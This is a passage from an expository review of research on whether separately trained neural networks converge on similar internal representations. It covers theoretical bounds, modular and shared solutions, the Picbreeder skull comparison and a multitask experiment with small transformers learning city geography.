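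To restore the link, they replaced the KL divergence with a distance based on how the difference between two models' log-probabilities varies across inputs and labels. Unlikely labels then count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is their number of dimensions. Dissimilarity is 0 for representations that are identical up to the permitted linear changes, and about 1 for those with nothing in common. The guarantee is therefore useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was 1.55. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound using the distance between the raw scores that go into the softmax, and shows that this distance is zero exactly when the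 dissimilarity is zero.

Ordinary training does not directly minimise either distance, but other factors may reduce them. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks 16 to 256 units wide on the same simple classification problems. The wider networks were closer to each other under the team's distance and had more similar representations. Because the problems were the same at every width, this result supports Huh and colleagues' explanations based on model size more than it does the multitask scaling hypothesis.

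### When equal outputs leave the hidden layer free

The linear theorem applies only to the layer just before the output. Even perfect agreement on the outputs can leave the representation in an earlier hidden layer almost entirely undetermined. Braun and colleagues studied this in the two-layer linear networks of the last section, which compute W₂W₁x from a hidden representation W₁x. They described every pair of weight matrices that fits the training data as well as possible, and then three narrower groups of solutions.

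| Solution | What it keeps as small as possible | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The combined map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations and readout weights | Determined by the data |
| Minimum weight norm | The weights of both layers | Determined by the data |

The general solutions leave great freedom in how a network represents its inputs. On a task that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose a perfect solution whose hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. They also took a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits and rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image.

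For each of the two types of minimum-norm solution, the hidden representation is unique up to rotation and reflection, so any two networks of the same type that learn from the same data have the same kernel. The two types have different kernels unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different representational geometries, even though minimizing its own norm leaves each network only one possible geometry.

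Noise can explain why a network would end up with one of the more restricted solutions, but only noise of the right kind. Consider a network with one hidden unit, weights w₁ and w₂, and a task that requires w₂w₁ = 1. If noise ξ disturbs the input, the output changes by w₂w₁ξ = ξ, whatever the separate weights are. Now suppose that independent errors with variance σ² disturb the weights instead, and that the input is 1. The variance of the output is then

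(w₁² + w₂²)σ² + σ⁴

When both weights are 1, the first term is 2σ². When w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, it is about 100σ². Requiring robustness to errors in the weights therefore penalises lopsided scaling. Braun and colleagues prove the general version, in which noise in the parameters selects exactly the minimum-representation-norm solutions. Requiring robustness to errors in the input does not penalise lopsided scaling, and neither does requiring good performance on new data, which depends only on the combined map W₂W₁.

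In these networks, the tasks determine the geometry, but it is unique only because of a preference for small norms. This also affects how to interpret comparisons between networks. Braun and colleagues found that how well a linear regression predicts one network's activations from another's depended mainly on the networks' types of solution, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

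### A proof of perfect alignment

In one setting, training alone makes the representations of different networks agree completely. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study two deep linear networks that may differ in depth, width and starting weights. Each network sits between two frozen matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger architecture. The networks learn the same targets from different views of the same data. One network receives Z₁x and the other Z₂x, where x is the underlying input and Z₁ and Z₂ are any invertible matrices. The targets are a linear function of x plus random noise independent of x.

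Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer of one network will match every layer of the other up to rotation and overall scale, giving a CKA of 1. This is surprising because almost none of the networks' perfect solutions have this property. Invertible changes that don't affect the output usually break the match.

The proof relies on a property of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version of gradient descent that uses small random batches of data. To a first approximation, SGD with a small learning rate η minimises

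average loss + η × average squared length of the gradient

so among solutions with the same loss, it prefers the one with the smallest gradients. Suppose we scale one layer up and the next one down by the same factor. The output is the same, but the gradient for one layer shrinks while the gradient for the other grows, and only one balance between them makes the total as small as possible. Ziyin and Chuang apply this to every possible linear change between neighbouring layers. They then solve for the hidden representation, and the frozen matrices and the view of the data drop out of the answer.

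This is closer to Braun and colleagues' result than it may look. For a network with two layers, nothing frozen, and independent noise of equal strength on each of its N outputs, the gradient penalty is proportional to

N × (average squared length of W₁x) + ‖W₂‖² × (average squared length of x)

Small random errors of equal variance in all the weights add the same expression to the expected loss, apart from a constant. So in this simple case, SGD's preference for small gradients and robustness to noisy weights select the same geometry.

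Weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, works against the alignment because it penalises W₁ rather than the activations W₁x. The solution then depends on how large each feature is in the network's view of the data. The match also fails if the learning rate is so small that SGD's extra preference disappears, since the result then depends on the starting weights. It can fail if each network's data contain features that the other's lack, or if one network learns a linearly transformed version of the targets.

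Ziyin and Chuang write that their mechanism "has nothing to do with multitasking". The task does matter, since both networks have to learn the same targets, but a single task is enough, and the theorem doesn't cover the effect of adding more. The model is also unrealistic because every layer matches every other layer, even within one network, as the middle layers do little more than rotate what they receive. Kornblith and colleagues could tell the layers of real image classifiers apart almost every time, so something in those networks must break the perfect match.

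Other theorems restrict the model to guarantee that representations agree in geometry. According to *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), two networks with the same outputs have nearly the same internal representations, up to rigid transformations such as rotations, if the part of each network after the representation neither stretches nor shrinks distances much. This condition rules out a readout that multiplies a weak feature by 10. It is hard to test in practice, though many popular training penalties push networks towards it.

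*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) is about models that learn by predicting the representation of one piece of data from another. If pictures and captions are both complete descriptions of the same underlying states, and the states pair up in the same way in both kinds of data, then a picture model and a caption model solve the same optimisation problem in different coordinates. If the best solutions to that problem are all rotations of one another, the two models must agree up to rotation. In the paper's worked-out version, the features must be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which already rules out stretching. Real captions are also far from complete descriptions, because they leave out much of what is in a picture.

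### General agents and their world models

Another kind of theorem puts more weight on the breadth of an agent's abilities. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Each action in each state has some probability of leading to each other state, and a *world model* is an approximation of those probabilities. The agent receives goals, each of which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between several such sequences. It is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

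From the agent's choices alone, one can then recover every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate world model if it meets this standard on long enough goals.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light with an unknown probability P. The agent can go left and try to get at most k flashes from n presses, or go right and try to get more than k. A competent agent usually goes wherever success is more likely, so it goes right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches when k is close to nP, so dividing that k by n gives an estimate of P.

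The kind of goal matters as well as the number of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that no such method works on agents that only have to achieve an immediate outcome, since such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. With longer goals, the proof only requires the agent to be good at a fairly small set of them. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

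The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it beyond those conditions. Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, contains the information in a world model. The agent need not use that model for planning in either setting.

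The theorem constrains the information in an agent but not the geometry of its representations, because the recovery method doesn't use the agent's activations. If we stretch or rearrange a hidden layer and adjust the next layer to compensate, the policy stays the same, and so does the world model recovered from it. Two competent agents in the same environment must contain nearly the same transition probabilities, but their representations could have a CKA close to zero. A linear probe might not even find the probabilities in the activations for a particular state, because the method infers them from the agent's choices across many goals.

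*Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes the same limit for tasks in general. Any representation sufficient for a finite list of tasks must determine the coarsest state that separates inputs with different answers, but it can also keep distinctions that no task needs.

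## Can a model escape the argument with separate or duplicated parts?

A model can be good at many tasks without using one representation for all of them. In a *modular solution*, each task has a separate module with its own hidden units and readout. Each module has to support only its own task, so it is as unconstrained as a model that does nothing else. Adding a task adds a module and leaves the existing ones unchanged. In a *redundant solution*, the model holds several copies of the same feature, and the number of copies changes how much that feature counts in the model's geometry. Both kinds of model can perform perfectly, so adding tasks apparently need not make competent models more alike.

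### One module per task

In the intersection argument, a single representation has to support every task. A model with a separate module for each task can pair any design that supports the first task with any that supports the second. In the world with four states, the first two tasks allowed four partitions each but had only one in common. A model with two modules therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 possible designs. A third module, for telling {1,4} from {2,3}, raises the number to 64.

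This is consistent with the rule that an added task never enlarges the solution set, because the rule applies to a fixed class of models and here each new task adds units. If both modules had been there from the start, the second task would have cut the second module's options from 15 partitions to four and left the first module's options unchanged.

This escape is only partial. If we treat all the modules' units as one long vector, that vector separates all four states in every one of the 16 designs, because any two states with the same answer in the first task have different answers in the second. The 16 designs therefore carry the same information. A linear readout that works on one module also works on the whole vector if it gives every other unit a weight of zero. A modular model is thus an ordinary member of the solution set and must contain everything the tasks require.

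The tasks do not determine how much each module contributes to the kernel. The kernel of the joined vector is the sum of the modules' kernels, because a dot product over all the units is the sum of the dot products over each module's units. Multiplying one module's activations by ten multiplies its part of the sum by 100. The two four-state models with a CKA of 0.02 are both modular in this way, with one unit for a and another for b.

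If researchers compared such networks module by module, the unit for a in one model would perfectly match the unit for a in the other. In larger models, the modules may also differ internally, for instance by keeping distinctions that their own task doesn't need. Researchers would also have to find the modules first, because a trained network doesn't have them labeled.

### A hundred copies of one feature

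Copying a feature has the same effect on geometry as scaling it up. If 100 units all hold a at scale 1, together they add 100 × a(i)a(j) to the kernel entry for inputs i and j. A single unit that holds a at scale 10 adds the same amount, because 10 × 10 = 100. The two cases are therefore the same under both CKA and nearest-neighbour comparisons. This is why the duplicated networks of Yamins and Nayebi scored 0.02, like the rescaled ones.

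Copying a feature into 100 units and scaling a single unit by 10 give the same protection against noise. If every unit has independent noise with variance σ², averaging the 100 copies reduces the variance to σ²/100, and so does dividing the scaled unit by 10. A network may therefore benefit from several copies of an important feature. Copying can also work when limits on a unit's output prevent scaling. A tanh unit, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, cannot represent a feature at scale 10, but 100 such units can together have the same effect. Limiting the readout weights doesn't rule out copies either, because reading 100 copies requires smaller weights than reading one. A limit on total squared activity does rule them out, because copying and scaling both raise the feature's squared activity a hundredfold.

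### When sharing is cheaper

One objection is that training favours solutions without separate or duplicated parts, because such parts are wasteful. Whether it does depends on how training penalises solutions. Weight decay gives a penalty, half the sum of the squared weights, that we can calculate exactly for a network with two linear layers.

Suppose two tasks both need the input x₁. With separate modules, each task has one hidden unit, with an incoming weight p and an outgoing weight 1/p. The weight penalty for each module is ½(p² + 1/p²), which has a minimum of 1 at p = 1, so the minimum for the pair is 2.

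If the tasks share one hidden unit, the network needs one incoming weight p and two outgoing weights of 1/p. The cost is

½(p² + 2/p²)

This is lowest when p² = √2, where it equals √2, or about 1.41, which is 29% less than with separate modules. For n tasks that all need x₁, the minimum is n with separate modules and √n with a shared unit, so 100 tasks give 100 and 10 respectively.

Now suppose the second task needs a different input, x₂, at right angles to the first. Two separate units have a total penalty of 2, and no other arrangement has a lower one. In general, the lowest possible penalty for a two-layer linear network is the *nuclear norm* of its combined map W₂W₁, which is the sum of the map's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). When both tasks need x₁, the only non-zero singular value is √2. When one needs x₁ and the other needs x₂, there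 are two singular values of 1. If the tasks depend on directions of unit length at an angle θ to each other, the sum is √(2 + 2 sin θ).

| Angle between the tasks' directions | Separate modules | Cheapest solution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 30° | 2 | 1.73 | 13% |
| 60° | 2 | 1.93 | 3% |
| 90° | 2 | 2 | none |

So weight decay favours sharing modules only where tasks overlap, and for two tasks the advantage fades quickly as the overlap shrinks.

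The weight penalty does fix the modules' relative size, however. A module for x₂ with an incoming weight of 0.1 needs an outgoing weight of 10, which raises its penalty from 1 to about 50. The penalty is lowest when both modules have a scale of 1. Rotating the hidden layer so that every unit mixes x₁ and x₂ leaves the total penalty at 2 and doesn't change the kernel, so a modular network and a thoroughly mixed one can have a CKA of 1.

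Weight decay has a similar effect on copies. A hundred full-strength copies of x₁, each read with a weight of 1/100, incur a penalty of about 50. But if each copy has incoming and outgoing weights of 0.1, the whole group's penalty is ½(100 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.01) = 1, the same as for a single unit. Together, these weaker copies add 100 × 0.01 = 1 times the feature's original contribution to the kernel, so they don't change the geometry. Weight decay thus permits redundancy but removes its effect on CKA. The same arithmetic applies to ReLU units, because shrinking the input to such a unit shrinks its output by the same factor.

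As with the minimum-norm solutions of Braun and colleagues, the agreement in geometry comes from the penalty. Huh and colleagues rely on a similar bias when they say that deep networks favour simple fits to their data. But "simple" can describe either the function a network computes or the way it computes it. A shared network and a modular one can compute exactly the same function, so a preference for simple functions cannot distinguish between them, and the reply works only if networks favour simple internal computations.

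SGD also biases a network towards particular internals, and its bias can differ from weight decay's. *Learning the identity* (2026) examines a network that computes (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x and learns to reproduce its input from noisy examples. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the problem, but so do many other pairs in which one layer undoes what the other does. The solution SGD favours depends on the pattern of noise in the training targets and on how the network is parametrised. Two runs under the same conditions may therefore well agree, but changing the noise could change the solution even if the task stays the same.

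### Sharing also saves data

A second reason to share has to do with the number of examples a learner needs. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, considers a learner that faces many related tasks and looks for one set of features that suits all of them. In handwriting recognition, for example, a step that removes small rotations and shifts from an image helps with every letter. With n tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to

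a + b/n

Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the feature sets the learner chooses from. All the tasks contribute to finding the features, so each task has to supply only a fraction of the examples needed to find them.

If a is 100 and b is 10,000, a single task needs about 10,100 examples, ignoring constant factors. Ten tasks that share their features need about 1,100 each, and a hundred need about 200 each. A model with a hundred separate modules doesn't get this reduction, because each module has to find its features from its own examples. Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form for features that take yes-or-no values.

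Shared features can also help with new tasks. Baxter recounts an experiment in which a measure of distance between images, trained on 400 Japanese characters, helped a system learn 2,600 new ones. A separate module for each of the 400 characters would not have helped with the new ones.

The saving in examples depends on the tasks having useful features in common, as with weight decay. It also matters less as data become plentiful, since a module with far more than 10,100 examples can learn its task without shared features. The theorem is about performance, so two learners could find equally good features with quite different geometries. Baxter's result is therefore a reason to expect a model to share features among its own tasks, but not a reason to expect different models to have the same features.

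### Networks that learn fifteen tasks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) tested whether networks share parts between tasks or keep them separate. They trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks of the kind that neuroscientists give to animals. In some tasks, the network receives a direction on a circle and must respond in that direction or the opposite one, either at once or after a delay. In others, it must combine, compare or categorise two stimuli. A separate input indicates which task to do. Every unit can connect to every other, so the design doesn't force the network to keep its tasks apart or to combine them.

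To see how the networks worked, Driscoll and colleagues looked for *fixed points*, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A network can remember a direction, for instance, with a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The team calls such a structure, together with the activity around it, a *dynamical motif*. To check whether two tasks used the same motif, they changed the task input from one task to the other in 20 small steps and followed the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the points moved smoothly, but not if the relevant point jumped or changed its stability.

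One network learned two tasks that involved remembering a direction. One task required a response in that direction and the other in the opposite direction. While the stimulus was present, the network had to process it differently for each task, and it moved to a different fixed point for each. After that, both tasks only required it to remember where to respond, so it used the same ring for both.

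The pattern was similar with all 15 tasks. Those that required memory of a direction shared a ring, while two that required only a category shared a pair of fixed points, one per category. Three tasks had stages with computations so unusual that they formed clusters of their own. Another pair, an immediate response toward the stimulus and a delayed response away from it, used mostly separate directions of activity. (The test for sharing is less conclusive when it fails, because the team followed only one path between the task inputs, and another path might have been smooth.)

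Earlier work had found that silencing a cluster of units in such networks impaired only certain tasks, and Driscoll and colleagues traced this to the motifs. When they silenced the units responsible for delayed responses, the network failed at tasks with a delay, but its activity while a stimulus was present hardly changed. These networks therefore have modules, but the modules perform computations that several tasks share. If each task had its own module, silencing one would have impaired only one task.

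To test whether the networks shared motifs because they had no room to do otherwise, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times larger, with no noise. To their surprise, these still shared motifs. This counts against the idea that spare capacity by itself leads to separate modules. It doesn't show that competence alone leads to sharing, because their standard training penalised both large weights and high activity, and sharing can lower such penalties however much room there is. They attribute the sharing to the tasks being built from common subtasks, but allow that gradient descent may also play a part.

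Sharing also helped networks learn a new task, as Baxter's theory would suggest. The team trained networks on some of the tasks, froze all the existing connections, and then taught them a new task by adjusting only its task input. The new task was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Networks that had learned just two tasks, each using one of the necessary motifs, learned it about as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction learned it much more slowly and less reliably.

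Separate runs largely ended up with the same modules. Driscoll and colleagues trained three networks in each of 48 settings, varying features such as the activation function and the starting weights, and identified which task stages used similar units. The groupings were more alike across trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so they came from learning the tasks. Across networks, the same few tasks tended to have their own motifs. In networks with tanh units, similar clusters existed but did not line up with individual units.

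This means the networks divide up their work in similar ways, which is a looser similarity than sharing a geometry. The comparison scaled each unit's variance so that its largest value was 1, which would hide the rescaling that gave the four-state models a CKA of 0.02. The layout of the fixed points also varied. Two networks could both have a ring for memory and still arrange their stimuli quite differently.

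*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar division in 20 networks that each learned five tasks about choosing between options. Four tasks used largely overlapping directions of activity, although the one with three options needed an extra dimension. The fifth task required memory because it presented its options one after another, and its activity was nearly at right angles to that of the other four. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) report in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* that monkeys also reused patterns of neural activity when they switched between three related tasks.

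### Two ways to draw a skull

The strongest evidence that networks can fail to share comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compared two networks that draw the same image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the complete picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One can draw each hidden unit's activity in the same way.

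The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. The team converted this network into ordinary layers, then took a second network with the same architecture and new random weights and trained it with SGD to reproduce the first network's image of a skull. The two outputs look identical.

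In the evolved network's hidden units, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show an irregular patchwork of patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network may widen the mouth or close one eye, whereas in the trained network it distorts the skull in no clearly meaningful way.

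Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, redundantly in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that ought to be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*. They consider it unlikely that the trained network contains the same tidy features in a rotated form, a difference that would not affect CKA. The patchwork contains fine patterns that look nothing like a skull, and changing the weights along random directions gives the same contrast between the networks.

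This is a difficulty for the idea that each training example further constrains the representation. The examples cover every pixel, so no more data about the task could exist, and the architecture is the same, yet the hidden layers can still be very different. But drawing one skull is a single task, and the hidden layers have no other use, whereas the multitask scaling hypothesis predicts convergence when many tasks need the same features. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it comes to treat symmetry as a single regularity, but they leave the experiment to future work.

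The two halves of the skull resemble two tasks that need the same input, but a solution that shares work between them can be hard to reach even if it would take less effort. Kumar and colleagues point to the order of learning. In the evolved network's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later generations built on it. The SGD network was trained on the finished picture from the start and learned the halves separately, after which merging them would have required a reorganisation. Gradient descent may not be the cause, because when Woolley and Stanley used evolution in 2011 with a finished Picbreeder image as an explicit target, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals.

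We can't tell from this comparison whether separate training runs would fracture the representation of the skull in the same way. It compares an evolved network with a trained one, and two trained networks might resemble each other more than either resembles the evolved one. That would still be a kind of convergence, but toward a fractured representation, and it would come from a shared training method.

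### Can training repair the fractures?

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) holds that unified representations are rare among those that solve a given problem, which would explain why ordinary training seldom finds them. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to Picbreeder images, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. If that is right, a network's architecture affects whether its features are unified or fractured, even though either kind can produce the image.

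Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and rewarded the first network for activity that was easy to compress. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this made the hidden features more regular while leaving the output nearly identical. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the skull paper, so this is not an independent check. The result does fit the calculation with weight decay, because favoring certain internals changed the representation while the task stayed the same.

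They also trained small transformers to divide whole numbers modulo 97. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems with a non-zero divisor. A network could in principle learn a separate answer to each problem in its training set. This solution would be about as modular as possible, but it would fail on every problem left out. With weight decay alone, one transformer fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the others, a delay known as *grokking*. Adding the reward for compressible activity cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12.

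This example supports the Anna Karenina argument against the objection about modules better than the skull does. If a competent model must also solve problems outside the training set, it can't rely on a separate answer for each problem, because nothing would link the old problems to the new ones. It could still have milder redundancy, such as two working copies of the same method. We also can't tell from faster learning whether different runs ended with the same features.

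For language models, the evidence of fracture is mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the total wrong in all three attempts with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this to show that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have merged the procedures or just had enough examples for each of them to work, and we can't tell which from its correct answers.

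They also cite work on a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained the state of the board, but it appeared to compute that state with many local rules, each for a particular arrangement of pieces. A network can therefore use redundant computations to produce a single, readable representation. Two such networks might represent the same board state but have few rules in common.

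Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many subnetworks, have some modularity built in. Kumar and colleagues speculate that this could keep unrelated skills apart, that several experts might each have to learn the same principle, or that the experts are so large that the modularity makes little difference. They offer no measurements, and so no evidence on whether separately trained models divide the work in the same way. How much a different division would affect CKA depends on which activations are compared. If the comparison uses the hidden units of all the experts, two inputs that go to different experts share no active units, so their dot product is zero and the kernel depends heavily on the routing. But the experts' outputs go back into one common vector, where two models could have similar kernels even if they divided the work quite differently.

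## What happens when small transformers learn several tasks about the same cities?

In Park's experiment, small transformers that learned several tasks about the same cities came to represent them in more similar ways. The experiment is the most direct test of the multitask scaling hypothesis so far. It varies the number of tasks while keeping the network size, training length and underlying facts the same. A second part adds new cities to a trained network and shows that the shared representation is less unified than it looks.

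### Seven tasks on one map

The experiment uses 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat map by longitude and latitude. Each city's name is a random number below 10,000, unrelated to its location. The networks train only on lines of text such as "dist(c_865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree, and they learn to predict each line one character at a time. They are never given the coordinates, so they can infer the map only from the answers in these lines.

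| Task | Question | Layout of the cities in a network trained on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | Often a two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate local clusters |
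| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | Diffuse |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary around several cities? | Often a two-dimensional sheet |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | No map, because the network fails to learn |

Each network has six layers and a width of 128. Park repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds. To get a city's representation, Park gave the network the beginning of a question and recorded the activations, usually after the fifth layer, at the last digit of the city's number and at the punctuation mark after it. Together, the two positions give 256 numbers per city.

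Park left out the cities whose numbers begin with zero, roughly a tenth of the total. The networks put these cities in separate clusters, perhaps because numerical answers never begin with zero. If all the networks form these clusters, including the cities would have made the networks look more alike for a reason unrelated to geography.

### One task at a time

Six of the seven tasks can be learned alone, and in each case a linear probe recovers the cities' coordinates almost perfectly. But the six kinds of network don't arrange the cities in the same way. The CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. In every layer that Park compared, the networks trained on the distance task differed most from the others. Even networks trained on the same task could differ noticeably from one seed to another.

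The requirements of each task do not easily explain these layouts. A perimeter is a sum of distances, yet the perimeter networks often formed sheets and the distance networks formed threads. The distances between all the cities determine the map except for its position, its orientation and whether it is mirrored, so they determine the answers to every other task except compass. The inside task constrains the map much less, because doubling the map's width would not change any answer. If the layout depended mainly on how many maps a task rules out, the distance task should leave less freedom than the inside task, and there would be no obvious reason for the distance task to produce the most unusual networks.

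The timing also fits poorly with the Anna Karenina argument. In the networks trained on distance, angle or compass, the layout barely changed after the first 15% of training, although most of the gain in accuracy came later. Whatever determined whether the layout was threads, sheets or clusters therefore acted early.

Crossing fails differently. A network trained only on this task stays near chance and never forms a map, but it succeeds when trained on any other task as well. Park compares this with other findings that training on several tasks shortens the periods in which a network makes no progress. A yes-or-no answer about four cities probably gives little guidance to a network that has no representation of where they are. Training on the second task could produce a rough map, which the network can then use for crossing. If so, the two tasks share at least part of their representation,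 although under the objection about separate modules they need not.

### Adding a second task

Training on two tasks made the networks far more alike. At the fifth layer, CKA averaged over seeds was above 0.84 for every comparison between networks trained on different pairs of tasks. Networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds scored at least 0.89.

These two results test different parts of the argument. Networks trained on the same tasks with different seeds are samples from one solution set, so the spread among them shows how much the solutions that training reaches vary. The spread shrank when the networks learned two tasks instead of one, as the argument predicts. Park also kept network size fixed, which the intersection argument requires.

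Networks trained on different tasks, such as one on distance and angle and another on compass and perimeter, are a harder case because the intersection argument doesn't cover them. Park tested this by comparing pairs of networks with no task in common. One seed gave 105 such pairs with two tasks per network and 70 with three. The average CKA rose steeply from one task to two, and in layers 4 to 6 it levelled off at two or three tasks.

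A crossing network that has learned nothing has a similarity close to zero with all the others, so including it in the one-task average would exaggerate the gain. The 0.48 for the least similar one-task networks doesn't have this problem, and the rise from 0.48 to 0.84 is still large.

But the evidence for "more tasks, more alike" mostly shows that networks trained on two tasks are more alike than networks trained on one. The design can't test many more tasks per network, since two sets of four tasks from a pool of seven must overlap. A third task also has little room to help, because networks trained on different pairs of tasks are already almost as similar as networks trained on the same pair. This levelling off is compatible with the multitask scaling hypothesis, but the experiment can't show whether a tenth or hundredth task would still bring two networks closer.

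### Fewer solutions or a larger map?

*Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* (2026), a workshop paper on the first half of the study, reports that all the networks contain a linear map of the world (this must exclude the failed crossing network), and that training on several tasks amplifies this map until it dominates the principal components. In the network trained on all seven tasks, plotting these components shows something like a world map, without any probe.

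This suggests that the second task did not eliminate solutions that lacked a map. The map was already there with one task, and further tasks made it larger relative to the rest of the representation, which can raise CKA a great deal.

A small calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose two networks share the two directions of the map, and each also has ten private directions that are unrelated to the other network's. If the map accounts for a share s of each network's variance, split equally between its two directions, each map direction has variance s/2 and each private one has (1 − s)/10. The CKA between the networks is then

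2(s/2)² / [2(s/2)² + 10((1 − s)/10)²]

The score is 0.48 when s is 30% and 0.83 when s is 50%. The number of private directions is invented, so this isn't an estimate of what happened in Park's networks. But it shows that a moderate change in proportions could produce a rise of the observed size without either network gaining or losing a feature.

Weight decay is a plausible reason for the map to grow. In the two-layer linear network of the previous section, with weight decay, the best squared incoming weight for a unit shared by n tasks was √n. A unit shared by two tasks therefore has 1.41 times the variance of a one-task unit, and a unit shared by three has 1.73 times, so features become larger when more tasks use them. Park's transformers also had weight decay, but they are much more complicated, so the parallel is only suggestive. Lippl and Lindsey, in *Implicit regularization of multi-task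 learning and finetuning*, find a bias towards reusing features across tasks in two other simple kinds of network, one of them with a single hidden layer of ReLU units.

On this reading, the experiment supports the conclusion of the multitask scaling hypothesis better than it supports the reason Huh and colleagues give for it. If a network already encodes all the distances between the cities, the information needed for the angle task rules out no further representations, because the distances determine every angle. Adding the task can still change which representation is easiest to compute with or to learn, and the convergence seems to have come from that change.

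### How much the design builds in

All seven tasks are functions of the same two coordinates, so a shared solution exists by construction, and the experiment tests only whether training finds it. That is worth testing, since networks trained on one task had the same solution available and laid out their cities differently. But the lay summary of the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) goes too far when it describes convergence even for puzzles that "have nothing in common", because the puzzles all depend on the same map. Nobody knows whether the tasks that a large language model learns rest on such a small set of shared facts. If they don't, adding tasks might add task-specific features as fast as it strengthens shared ones.

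Park calls the support for the platonic hypothesis partial because the study covers only one architecture and one kind of data, a serious limitation for a claim about networks of different designs. In *When do neural networks learn world models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that networks trained on several tasks recover the hidden variables behind their data. The networks must have a bias towards low-degree functions, which combine only a few inputs at a time. This result is close to a theoretical counterpart of the city experiment, with the coordinates as the hidden variables. But the recovery in their theory is sensitive to the network's architecture, so two designs might respond differently to the same tasks.

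A subtler problem is that the variety of the training data rises with the number of tasks. Every network sees 42 million rows in training, so the multitask networks did not train for longer. But each task comes with its own million rows, so a one-task network goes through the same million rows 42 times, a two-task network goes through two million rows 21 times, and the seven-task network goes through seven million rows six times.

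A million rows seem to be enough to determine the map, which makes this less of a concern. Each distance question names two cities, so an average city appears in almost 400 of the million distance rows, and three distances to known cities that are not in a line are enough to fix a location. More rows would add little information about where the cities are, but they could still affect the layout, since a network that sees every row 42 times has more chance to memorise individual answers. A one-task network trained on two million distinct rows would be the right comparison for a two-task network.

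Huh and colleagues expect more data to produce convergence too, so for them this confound only leaves open which of two predicted causes was responsible. It matters more to anyone who wants to know whether tasks have an effect independent of the amount of data.

No independent replication of the city experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* cites the experiment but uses integers and permutations instead of cities.

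### Teaching the network about Atlantis

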